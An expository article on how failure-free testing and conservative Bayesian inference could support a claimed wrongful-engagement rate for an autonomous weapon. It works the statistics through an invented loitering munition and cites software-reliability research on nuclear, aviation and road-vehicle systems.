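# What evidence can justify a prior belief in the reliability of an autonomous weapon

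## Why failure-free testing needs a prior belief

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The official US definition, in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), uses the same criterion and includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop, provided they need no further input to attack. (According to CSIS's think-tank paper *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of this directive within 90 days, so the wording may have changed.) The part of the weapon system that selects and attacks targets is its lethal autonomous function. Before a state fields such a weapon, somebody has to judge how often that function will fail, and the most direct evidence is a series of trials in which it did not fail.

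A wrongful engagement occurs when the function attacks something that is not a permitted target, such as an ambulance, a bus or a soldier who has surrendered. A failure to engage occurs when it lets a permitted target pass. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A munition that never attacked anything would make no wrongful engagements, but it would have no military use. The Department of Defense rules out that solution in its glossary, where minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. The glossary otherwise uses "failure" very broadly, to include jamming, coding errors and human mistakes. Here it means only wrongful engagement, because that is the error the laws of war forbid.

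Many recent designs leave target recognition to a learned perception component, which is software trained on data to detect and classify objects from sensor input. Nobody knows how to write down, in terms of pixel values, what separates an armoured vehicle from a tractor. Developers therefore label a large number of images and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, often millions of them, until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The resulting program's behaviour depends on those numbers, and no line of its code stands for "tractor". With hand-written code, a reviewer can compare a requirement with the lines that implement it. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) describes aviation guidelines that are mainly concerned with this comparison.

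For a system in continuous control, such as the flight controls of an aircraft, engineers count failures per hour. For a system that must act only when a certain situation arises, they use the probability of failure on demand (pfd). *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor as an example. A lethal autonomous function also acts on demand. Each demand is a decision whether to attack an object in view, and the pfd is the chance that a randomly chosen demand ends in a wrongful engagement.

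Software does not wear out, and a program that fails on one exact input will fail on it every time. Its failures can still be given a probability because, as Rushby puts it, the failure is certain once the right circumstances occur, but those circumstances have a probability of occurring. A program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) therefore depends on its operational profile, meaning how often each kind of situation comes up in real use, and it changes with that profile even if the code stays the same. For example, a recogniser that confuses buses with troop carriers will appear very reliable in an empty desert, where there are no vehicles to confuse. An assessor can also accidentally overstate a weapon's reliability by counting thousands of easy decisions about rocks and bare fields as demands, which dilutes the few hard ones.

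### Counting failure-free demands

Suppose the true pfd is p and the demands in a trial are independent draws from the operational profile. The chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The classical test asks how large n must be before a function with a pfd as bad as p would be unlikely to pass. For confidence c, the condition is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

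With p = 0.001 and c = 0.95, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the trial needs 2,995 demands with no failures. At this confidence level, the number of demands needed is close to 3/p when p is small, so reducing p tenfold requires about ten times as many.

| Bound on the pfd | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
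| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reports a test of this size, with about 46,000 demands, run on the reactor protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, after the plant was licensed. Rushby puts the practical limit of such testing at a pfd of roughly one in ten thousand, and only where the test cases occur with exactly the probabilities of real operation. Reactor software is fairly easy to test this way because engineers can simulate the plant and face no adversary trying to deceive them.

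The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure and that the software doesn't change during the trial. If one demand fails, the classical calculation requires about 4,740 demands to support the same bound, instead of 2,995. But developers will want to fix a serious failure, such as an attack on a bus, and the repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood recommends the conservative course of treating the repaired program as new and restarting the count from zero. Requiring a failure-free trial can also reject a good product. A function with a true pfd of one in ten thousand, ten times better than the bound of one in a thousand, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 demands.

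Testing a system to the reliability that civil aviation requires would take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years with one copy of the system, 114,155 years with ten copies running in parallel, and 114 years with ten thousand. These are the shortest possible tests because they stop at the first failure, and stopping so early makes their statistical errors very large.

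Butler and Finelli's figure of 114,000 years applies to a system that must respond correctly many times a second. Testing takes far less time when inputs arrive rarely and each can be run quickly. They calculate that a system receiving one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need 1.32 years for the same target. Engagement decisions are also rare, and a simulator could run a great many of them overnight. Butler and Finelli thought such cases were of little use for real-time control, partly because checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it. For a weapon, it is harder still to make the simulated demands resemble the real ones, including smoke, decoys and refugees. If they don't, even a million of them support a reliability bound only for the simulated conditions.

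### Prior and posterior

The phrase "95% confidence" in the classical calculation is easy to misread. It describes the procedure: a function with a pfd worse than one in a thousand would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. It does not give the probability that this particular function, having passed, meets the bound. For that an assessor needs a belief to start from, and Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change it. The prior is the set of probabilities that the assessor holds before seeing the results, and the posterior is the set held afterwards. The rule is

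P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence).

Suppose an assessor thinks a function is either good, with a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000, or bad, with a probability of 1 in 100. The function then passes 100 demands without failure, which has probability 0.990 if it is good and 0.366 if it is bad. If the assessor began at even odds, the posterior probability that the function is good is 0.990 / (0.990 + 0.366), or about 73%. An assessor who began at 10% ends at 23%, and one who began at 90% ends at 96%. After the same trial, only the third assessor can report more than 95% confidence that the function is good, and that assessor was already 90% confident before testing.

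A longer trial would bring the three assessors closer to agreement, but only because the two hypotheses are so far apart. If the bad function instead had a pfd of one in 500, it would get through 100 demands without failure with probability 0.819, almost as often as the good one, and the assessor who began at even odds would end up only 55% confident that the function is good. Failure-free testing can separate terrible systems from decent ones in fairly few demands, but it needs very many to separate decent systems from excellent ones.

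It is tempting to escape all this with a prior that expresses no opinion. Littlewood and Strigini tried one. Let failures arrive at an unknown constant rate λ per hour, so that the chance of surviving t₀ hours is e^(−λt₀), and let the prior treat all values of λ alike. After t₀ hours without failure, Bayes' rule gives λ the posterior density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over that density gives

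P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability of running without failure is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has even odds of running for another thousand, and an assessor who wants even odds on a billion hours must first observe a billion hours without failure.

The same reasoning applies to demands. If the prior spreads belief evenly over every pfd from 0 to 1, the chance of m further failure-free demands after n failure-free ones is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After 2,995 failure-free engagement decisions, an assessor with this prior is 95% sure that the pfd is below one in a thousand, but puts the chance that the next 2,995 are also failure-free at just over 50%. The two figures are consistent, though a commander who heard only the 95% figure might be surprised that a failure in the next 2,995 decisions is almost as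 likely as not.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that their flat prior, which assumes an ignorant assessor, is unrealistic. They therefore asked what an assessor would have to believe before a failure-free test in order to conclude afterwards that the system meets its requirement. Suppose the requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the developers can test for only a thousand. The test then contributes almost nothing to the conclusion. Under one of the priors that just suffice, the assessor already gives the software a 45.8% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test raises this to the required 50%. Under another, the starting figure is 49.9%.

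Their result allows an assessor to hold a strong prior, but they insist that it have a scientific foundation. An assessor of a lethal autonomous function therefore needs grounds for a favourable prior. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this burden because it works from one or two limited beliefs instead of a complete prior. Someone must still defend those beliefs, whether they concern a low probability of failure on demand (pfd) or a probability of perfection, which is the chance that the software will never fail in its stated use.

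### Weapon and crew together

A prior has to be about a specific rate, and for weapons it is not obvious which one. Nathan Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that a weapon is reliable or unreliable only for a given task, setting, and user. His plainest example is a rifle judged only by how often it jams. It will jam more in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and perhaps even more in a sandy desert, but a trained marine who keeps clearing sand from the breech may find it more reliable in the desert than a novice would elsewhere. Wood extends this argument to autonomous weapons, whose reliability also depends on the people who maintain them, arm them, and choose where to send them. He wants to compare humans using autonomous weapons with humans using conventional ones.

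Wood's other main example concerns wrongful engagement. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest radio source in its search field and generally cannot tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If it is fired into an area that contains both, it may well destroy the civilian one. Wood argues that this does not make the missile unreliable, because it did what it was designed to do, and that the fault lies with whoever negligently used it there.

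This is plausible as an account of blame, but it points towards a stricter standard than he perhaps intends for the rate that an assessor must show. If reliability belongs to weapon and crew together, the destroyed transmitter counts as a failure of the pair, even if the missile followed its design exactly. The operational profile must include the launches that real crews will order, including careless ones. A laboratory figure for the recogniser alone is not a substitute, and neither is the assumption that all users are competent.

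Wood is also sceptical of single, general reliability scores. A pfd tied to a stated profile largely avoids that criticism, but each profile then needs its own testing. An assessor who wants a separate bound of one in a thousand for each of five settings, say desert, forest, town, snow and coast, would need 5 × 2,995, or 14,975, failure-free demands under classical testing. Wood presents attention to context as a corrective to blanket verdicts against autonomous weapons, but it also increases the evidence that any favourable verdict needs.

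People are also slow and expensive to test. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, observe that AI testing usually relies on huge numbers of runs, whereas a trial with human users can recruit some tens of participants at best for most systems. They add that a system whose algorithm is 95% reliable, but whose users struggle to make up for its errors, may do worse in practice than one at 90% that suits its users better. The comparison is hypothetical, but it explains why an assessor cannot simply test the algorithm a million times and add the crew afterwards. The crew influences a lethal autonomous function mostly before launch, by choosing the area, time and permitted target, because the function needs nothing from them afterwards.

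### The example munition

The worked numbers use one invented weapon, called the example munition. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, looks for a target and dives onto it. Before launch, the crew sets a search area and a time limit. A learned perception component, the target recogniser, examines the camera images and proposes an engagement when it classifies an object as a permitted target. A guard, a simple and separately verified check, can then block the proposal, for instance because the object lies outside the search area. If the guard lets the proposal through, the munition attacks and a fuze sets off the warhead. The manufacturer took the fuze from an older weapon, wrote a new guard, and retrained the recogniser from an earlier version.

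The claim to be shown, with 95% confidence, is that the munition commits a wrongful engagement on at most one demand in a thousand when a trained crew uses it under a stated operational profile. That figure is a choice, since the Department of Defense's directive contains no failure rate. The directive requires testing that provides "sufficient confidence" and assigns an under secretary to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. There is a parallel in the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear plant. The plant's designers first required a probability of failure on demand of one in ten thousand, but, as Littlewood recounts, the available evidence fell short of that. The expert consensus settled on one in a thousand, which proved sufficient when the safety case for the whole plant was re-examined.

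One in a thousand is a modest claim by the standards of safety engineering, and it would not reassure people living under the search area. A force whose munitions made 10,000 engagement decisions could attack ten wrong targets on average and still meet it. Even this bound is hard to demonstrate by testing with crews. If fifty operators each took the munition through ten realistic engagements and none ended in a wrongful attack, the 500 failure-free demands would support a bound of about six in a thousand at 95% confidence, which is six times too high. That calculation also treats ten decisions under the same operator as independent, which they probably are not. The other 2,495 demands needed for one in a thousand must come from simulation that someone can show to be realistic, or a justified belief about the munition must make up for them.

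## How conservative Bayesian inference uses a limited prior

An assessor can usually defend only a few statements about a weapon before testing it. For the example munition, evidence about the fuze and the guard might justify 90% confidence that the pfd is at most one in 10,000. It would give little basis for judging whether a worse pfd is more likely to be one in 2,000 or one in 20. Bayes' rule requires a probability for every possible value, so analysts commonly pick a convenient curve that fits the stated belief and take the remaining probabilities from it.

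Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that such a curve adds assumptions nobody has justified. Plentiful data soon outweigh those assumptions, but when a trial produces no failures, the assumptions can decide the result. Suppose two assessors both give 90% probability to a pfd of exactly one in 10,000. One spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all worse values up to 1, and the other places it just above one in a thousand. After 500 failure-free demands, the first puts the chance of a pfd above one in a thousand at 0.014%, and the second puts it at 6.6%. They saw the same trial and started from the same defensible belief, so the difference comes only from where they placed the 10%. The even spread gives the lower figure because nearly all the bad values it covers are so high that 500 demands would have exposed them, even though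 including such values looks cautious.

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor specifies only part of the prior distribution, such as 90% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most one in 10,000. The calculation covers every complete distribution consistent with that partial prior. Each distribution gives a posterior confidence in the claim, and the assessor reports the lowest.

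The method grew out of arguments like those over the reactor protection software at Sizewell B. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, recall that some of the reasoning there seemed to be that people who were fairly confident of one in 10,000 could claim only one in a thousand and treat that figure as certain. They wanted to know when that step is justified, and how much doubt about the stronger claim is acceptable when making the weaker one.

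An assessor who specifies only part of a prior can need far more failure-free demands than one who specifies all of it. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) started from the uniform prior, which treats all pfds from 0 to 1 alike. They then kept only the probabilities it gives to three ranges: up to one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. To predict with 99% probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed, an assessor with the full uniform prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands, while an assessor with only the three probabilities needs 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the shape of the uniform prior inside each range, which few assessors could defend.

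### Deriving the worst case

Suppose the partial prior is a single statement, that the pfd is at most ε with probability θ. The assessor wants to claim that the pfd is at most p, where p is larger than ε. As in the classical calculation, a function with pfd x passes n demands with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior confidence in the claim is

A / (A + B),

where A is the sum of (1 − x)ⁿ over all the prior belief at or below p, each value weighted by its probability, and B is the same sum over the belief above p. The worst prior makes A as small and B as large as the partial prior permits.

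The belief at or below ε must total θ, but it may lie anywhere in that range. Since (1 − x)ⁿ falls as x rises, this belief contributes least to A when all of it sits at ε. So under the worst prior, if the developers met their goal, they only just met it.

The remaining belief, 1 − θ, lies somewhere above ε. Any part of it between ε and p would favour the claim, and nothing in the partial prior requires any to be there. The worst case therefore has all of it above p. B is then largest if those bad functions had the best possible chance of passing the trial, which means a pfd as close to p as possible. So the whole of 1 − θ sits just above p, and

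confidence ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿθ / [(1 − ε)ⁿθ + (1 − p)ⁿ(1 − θ)].

No complete prior that agrees with the assessor's statement can give a lower figure. No such prior gives exactly this figure, because belief placed exactly at p would satisfy the claim, but some come arbitrarily close. Nobody has to believe that the munition's pfd can take only two values. As Salako and Muhammad point out, the worst prior is a harsh reading of the evidence, and the constraints contain the assessor's actual beliefs.

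The formula is easier to use as odds. Before the trial, the odds on the claim in the worst case are θ to 1 − θ, and each failure-free demand multiplies them by (1 − ε)/(1 − p). Reaching confidence c therefore takes

n ≥ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]

demands. With p at one in a thousand and ε at zero, the multiplier is about 1.001 per demand, so a single success is worth very little.

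### Demands needed for the example munition

For the munition, p is 0.001 and c is 0.95. One column of the table below sets ε to zero, which makes θ the assessor's probability of perfection. The other uses the weaker belief that the pfd is at most one in 10,000.

| Prior confidence θ | Failure-free demands, ε = 0 | Failure-free demands, ε = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,140 | 5,710 |
| 0.3 | 3,790 | 4,211 |
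| 0.5 | 2,943 | 3,270 |
| 0.7 | 2,097 | 2,329 |
| 0.9 | 747 | 830 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

(For θ = 0.1 and ε = 0 the formula gives 5,139.1, which rounds up to 5,140.)

The classical calculation requires 2,995 demands regardless of the assessor's prior confidence. With ε at zero, the conservative Bayesian method requires the same number when θ equals c/(1 + c), which is about 0.49 here. An assessor more confident than that can stop earlier, and one who is less confident must continue for longer. If an assessor with θ = 0.1 stopped at 2,995 demands, the guaranteed confidence would be only 69%. This is consistent with the classical 95%, which means that a bad function would pass such a trial at most 5% of the time. An assessor who thought beforehand that the function was probably bad still has reason to suspect that it passed by luck.

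The last row of the table should also be treated with some caution, because an assessor who begins with 95% confidence in the stronger claim already has 95% confidence in the weaker one and needs no trial. Even raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 removes 2,196 demands. CBI protects against unnoticed assumptions, but not against an openly stated θ that is too high. A manufacturer that wants to save on testing has an incentive to argue for a high θ.

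The choice of ε also matters, because under the worst prior, testing has to distinguish a function at ε from one just above p, and the two behave more alike as ε approaches p. At θ = 0.9, the requirement rises from 830 demands when ε is one in 10,000 to 1,494 when it is one in 2,000. When ε is nine in 10,000, the requirement is 7,466 demands, more than twice the classical figure, even though the assessor began 90% sure that the claim was true.

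Testing cannot support a claim that the pfd is below ε. Suppose the assessor believes the pfd is at most one in 10,000 but wants to claim it is at most one in 20,000. In the worst prior, all the favourable belief is at one in 10,000, where the claim is false. Bayes' rule cannot assign belief to values that had none in the prior, so the guaranteed confidence in the claim stays at zero even after a million successes. Bishop and colleagues think most experts would find this too harsh, since a very long clean record ought to count for something. The assessor can avoid this result by stating a further belief about some smaller pfd, but Bishop and colleagues add that experts are notoriously bad at judging such extreme probabilities.

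### Road vehicles

The best-known figures for this method concern self-driving cars. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, first stated the theorem in a form that allows for failures, and the 2020 study repeats that paper's mileages. Each mile counts as a trial and each death as a failure. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A widely cited RAND Corporation study, using classical statistics, found that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving vehicle is at least as safe.

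Zhao and colleagues suppose that the developers aimed for a vehicle a hundred times safer than human drivers. If an assessor's prior confidence that they succeeded is 90%, 69 million fatality-free miles are enough, which is a quarter of the classical requirement. If it is only 10%, the requirement is 476 million miles, more than 70% above the classical one.

The 90% is an illustration that they do not derive from any vehicle's record. They suggest that it might rest on simple safety channels without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify those by established methods. The 69 million miles apply to a finished vehicle on unchanging roads, with the same death rate for every mile. (They prove a separate theorem about two versions for an updated vehicle.) To defend the constant rate, they again cite the safety channels, which might keep the overall rate low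 and steady while the learned parts change. Without such channels, both the strong prior and the constant rate lose much of their support.

### What one failure does

If the munition attacks a bus on demand 600, an assessor who relied on a probability of perfection must reduce that probability to zero, because a perfect function cannot fail. The worst prior puts all the remaining belief on failure probabilities above p, so the guaranteed confidence in the claim is zero however many successes follow.

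An assessor who believed in a small but non-zero pfd can regain confidence after a failure, though slowly. If the pfd is x, the chance of exactly one failure at a given point in n demands is x(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹, which is tiny when x is very small. The worst prior therefore moves the favourable belief from ε to the lowest pfd that the assessor considers possible, where the failure would have been least likely. The calculation then needs a lower limit on the pfd, which had no effect while the record was clean. Zhao and colleagues justify such a limit for cars by pointing out that even perfect software cannot prevent every burst tyre.

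Suppose the assessor of the munition is 90% confident that its pfd is at most one in 10,000, and certain that it is no lower than one in a million. Without a failure, 830 demands were enough. With one failure, the total rises to 7,660, against about 4,740 for the classical method. If the lower limit is one in 100 million instead, the total is 12,256, even though this limit allows for a better munition. The total rises because a better munition would be less likely to fail, which makes the failure stronger evidence that the munition is a bad one.

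The vehicle figures show a similar jump. Zhao and colleagues require 3.88 billion miles to support a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after a single death, with the same 90% prior, compared with 1.15 billion miles under a uniform prior.

In practice, developers would repair the recogniser, and the assessor would have to decide how much the old record still counts. Littlewood advised treating the repaired program as new and restarting the count. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. Under the uniform prior, the requirement for the next 46 demands then rises from 4,602 to 9,229. Restarting has another weakness under CBI. An assessor who returns to θ = 0.9 for the repaired munition needs only 747 more demands, but the same developers and methods have just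 produced an imperfect version, which should lower θ before the count restarts.

### Each claim has its own worst prior

The worst prior derived above applies to one kind of claim, a bound on the pfd held with a stated confidence. A commander may want a different figure, such as the chance that the next engagement goes wrong or that a whole campaign passes without a wrongful attack, and each of these has its own worst prior.

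Bishop and colleagues worked with the chance of failure on the next randomly chosen demand, which is the average of the pfd over the assessor's beliefs. Before any testing, the worst prior for this average puts all the doubt at a pfd of 1, meaning a function that always fails. An assessor who believes the pfd is at most one in 10,000 would therefore need 99.91% confidence in that belief to treat one in 1,000 as a safe figure. A short trial lowers the safe figure quickly, because a function that always fails cannot pass even one demand. With 99% confidence in a pfd of at most one in 2,000, the safe figure falls from about one in 95 before testing to about one in 1,750 after 50 failure-free demands. Further failure-free demands bring it closer to one in 2,000 but never below it.

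For the munition with θ = 0.9 and ε = 0, after 747 demands, this average is highest if the doubtful 10% sits at a pfd of about 0.0014. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most one in 19,000. If the assessor used that same prior for the original claim, they would get 96.2% confidence in a pfd of at most one in a thousand, when the guaranteed figure is 95%. Zhao and colleagues stress that errors of this kind always make the system look better. No prior that fits the same beliefs can give a lower confidence than the correct worst prior.

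Salako and Muhammad solve the problem for a run of future demands. Suppose the munition has passed n demands and the force plans m more. With probability of perfection θ, and the doubt placed at some pfd y, the chance that all m succeed is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − y)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − y)ⁿ].

The worst y is an intermediate value, because a function with a much larger y would probably have failed in the trial, and one with a much smaller y will probably survive the campaign. After 747 failure-free demands and with θ = 0.9, the worst y for another 747 demands is close to one in a thousand, and the chance of a clean run is at least 97.4%. For a campaign of 10,000 demands, the worst y drops to about one in 3,600, and the guaranteed chance falls to 92.2%. An assessor who kept y at one in a thousand for this longer campaign would report 95% instead.

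As the planned campaign grows without limit, the guarantee falls towards 90%, the value of θ. A function with a very small but non-zero pfd could pass any finite trial and still fail eventually, so the trial adds nothing to a guarantee about the indefinite future.

### When the tests may not be independent

All these calculations treat the demands in a trial as independent draws, but there are good reasons to doubt this for a loitering munition. A recogniser that misreads one bus in heavy rain is likely to misread the next one on the same road, and a simulator that renders every village from the same few models may never produce a scene that would cause a failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) presents a method that lets the assessor believe the demands are independent without being certain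 of it.

Their model adds one number to the pfd x: the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals x, demands are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. If it is smaller, failures and successes tend to alternate. The chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − x)[1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ is 1, the bracket equals 1 and the expression is 1 − x for every n. The trial then amounts to repeating a single test. A function with a pfd of one in a thousand would pass 99.9% of the time, whether the trial lasted ten demands or ten million.

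Salako and Zhao extended the method to partial priors in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Let d be the assessor's prior probability that outcomes cluster, with d no larger than 1 − θ. For a munition that may be perfect, the guaranteed confidence in the claim becomes

θ / [θ + (1 − θ − d)(1 − p)ⁿ + d(1 − p)].

The last term does not shrink as n grows, so it limits the confidence that testing can provide. With θ = 0.9 and d = 0.01, the munition needs 879 failure-free demands instead of 747, and confidence can never exceed 98.9%. With d = 0.05, the limit is 94.7%, so no trial, however long, can support the claim at 95% confidence. For an assessor with θ = 0.1, even a 1% doubt about independence keeps confidence below 95%.

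The result is stranger if the assessor believes only that the pfd is small, not that the munition may be perfect. The table gives the guaranteed confidence that the munition's pfd is at most one in a thousand, with θ = 0.9 throughout.

| Failure-free demands | ε = 1 in 10,000, no doubt about independence | ε = 1 in 10,000, 1% doubt | ε = 0, 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
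| 4,500 | 99.8% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 37.8% | 98.9% |

In the middle column, confidence peaks at around 4,500 demands and then falls towards zero, even though every demand succeeds. A function with a pfd of one in 10,000 has less than a 1% chance of completing 50,000 independent demands without a failure, but a worse function would almost certainly appear to do so in a trial that cannot detect its failures. After that many recorded successes, a faulty trial becomes the better explanation. Salako and Zhao mention that this could happen because the test cases are unrepresentatively easy or because the procedure that marks the answers overlooks failures.

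A small doubt about independence can greatly weaken an assessor's claim. In Salako and Zhao's example of 100,000 failure-free tests, an assessor who is sure of independence and whose prior belief concerns a pfd of at most one in 100,000 can claim a pfd of about one in 21,000 with 99% confidence. If the same assessor gives clustering a probability of 0.35%, the claim weakens to one in ten. Allowing for the possibility that outcomes alternate hardly changes the claim while no test has failed, because a long run of successes is strong evidence against alternation.

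The model links each demand only to the one before and assumes the same kind of dependence throughout the trial, so it would miss a recogniser that fails only at dusk. It also implies that a few isolated failures, if followed by a very long run of successes, can eventually leave an assessor more confident than no failures would, because the assessor then knows that the trial can register a failure. The munition's assessor could look for such evidence without a wrongful engagement by running a deliberately faulty recogniser through the same simulator and checking whether the scoring catches it. If that reduced the doubt about clustering from 5% to 1%, the claim would require 879 demands, whereas at 5% it is unreachable.

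## Never failing and seldom failing are different claims

When a munition completes a very long trial without failing, a small doubt about whether the results are independent can cancel the benefit of a prior belief that it seldom fails, but not the benefit of a prior belief that it may never fail. The second belief is therefore very useful to an assessor, but it can be justified for few parts of a weapon.

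### What perfection means

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, call software perfect if it will never fail in a particular operating environment, however much it is used there. The assessor decides which failures count. For the munition, only wrongful engagements count, so a recogniser that missed every second tank could still be perfect.

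A program is correct if it does what its written specification requires, which is different from being perfect. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the word "correctness" because detailed requirements are often wrong, and they use "perfection" only for the absence of critical failures. A guard that writes the wrong time in its log is incorrect but may be perfect. A program can also be correct but imperfect. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (2016), describes a program that must calculate the sine of a number to within 5% and never return a value above 1. If the programmer and whoever wrote the formal specification both forget the upper limit, a proof that the code meets the specification can succeed even though the program sometimes returns 1.04. A geofence specification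 that omitted a hospital inside the search area would have the same defect.

Unlike a very low pfd, perfection also does not depend on how often each situation arises, only on which situations can arise. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that a claim of perfection, which they call fault-freeness, can therefore carry over to a new use if the range of demands and the required responses stay the same. A perfect geofence check stays perfect when a force moves from open desert to a town, but a bound on its pfd would need a new trial there. The claim of perfection no longer carries over if the new use includes a demand outside the old range, such as a search area with more corners than the program can store.

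No trial can distinguish a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of zero from a tiny one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore define quasi-perfection as a pfd below some ε, chosen so that a failure is unlikely over the whole life of a system or fleet. Their example is a reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of no failure in those 100 demands, ε should be about one in 10,000. A force that expects to make 10,000 engagement decisions would need an ε of about one in a million for the same chance. Software that is quasi-perfect for one amount of use may not be for a larger amount. With a pfd of one in a million, it has a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 demands without failure, but only a 37% chance of getting through a million.

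The weaker notion still helps an assessor who argues from earlier products. Strigini and Povyakalo observe that nobody can know that an old product was perfect. At most, people know that it passed close scrutiny and ran for a long time without trouble, which supports a pfd at or near zero.

### A share of programs or a degree of belief

Any particular program is either perfect or not, so a 90% probability that it is perfect needs explaining. Zhao and colleagues distinguish two meanings. The figure can describe a development process, as the share of perfect programs among all those that comparable teams could write for the same problem with the same methods. They picture these programs as balls in an urn, and developing a program as drawing one ball. The figure can also describe one finished program, in which case it is an assessor's degree of belief that this program is perfect.

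Suppose an assessor thinks a process is equally likely to be one that produces perfect guards 60% of the time or one that produces them every time. Their degree of belief that the next guard is perfect is then 80%. Zhao argues that it makes no sense to attach a further level of confidence to that 80%, since it already expresses the assessor's uncertainty. If the guard later fails, the belief that it is perfect drops to zero. The assessor also learns that the process does not always succeed, so it must produce perfect guards 60% of the time, and their degree of belief that the same team's next guard is perfect starts at 60%.

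The θ in conservative Bayesian inference is a degree of belief about the particular munition a force will field, but the evidence for it often concerns the share of a group of systems that are free of faults or never fail. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose asking aircraft certifiers to imagine 100 systems that met a given set of assurance objectives and estimate how many might ever fail because of a flaw those objectives address. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, suggest counting the similar programs a company has produced and how many of them were apparently free of defects. They concede that such programs are usually too few, and not similar enough, to support a high degree of belief.

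### Covering a whole service life

Let θ be the probability of perfection and q the pfd that the software has if it is not perfect. The chance of getting through T independent demands without a failure is

θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ᵀ.

If θ is the probability that a system is perfect, its chance of operating without failure never falls below θ, however long the service. Zhao and colleagues show how much this matters for long service. For a 99% chance of no failure in 100 demands, a system needs a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about one in 10,000. The required pfd falls to one in 100,000 for 1,000 demands and one in a million for 10,000. A 99% probability of perfection is enough in all three cases. By the classical calculation, showing a pfd of one in a million with 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free demands.

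Bertolino and Strigini make the same comparison for real kinds of equipment. A critical system on one type of airliner might fly 3.6 million times over the life of the type, and with a pfd of one in ten million it would have a 70% chance of never failing. A critical system in a popular car might make three billion trips, and even a pfd of one in a billion would give it only a 5% chance of never failing. If an assessor could show that the probability of a dangerous defect was below 10%, the chance of never failing would exceed 90% for both systems.

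A moderate belief in perfection is also useful when combined with a clean record. Strigini and Povyakalo calculate that if an assessor gives a car's safety system a 50% probability of perfection, and the fleet then runs for a year without a failure, the chance of another clean year is above 80% even under the worst prior. Rushby and colleagues think aircraft certification works roughly this way. Test flights and a high probability of perfection justify the first six months with a small fleet, and the record from those months helps justify the next six with a larger one. A munition would fit this scheme badly, because a force may launch very few in peacetime and thousands in the first weeks of a war.

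A high θ gives no information about q. If a guard has a 90% probability of perfection, there could still be a 10% probability that it never blocks anything. Bertolino and Strigini recall that the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and that the first Space Shuttle software had a start-up fault with a probability above one in a hundred. Realistic testing finds faults like these quickly, so a belief in perfection does not replace testing.

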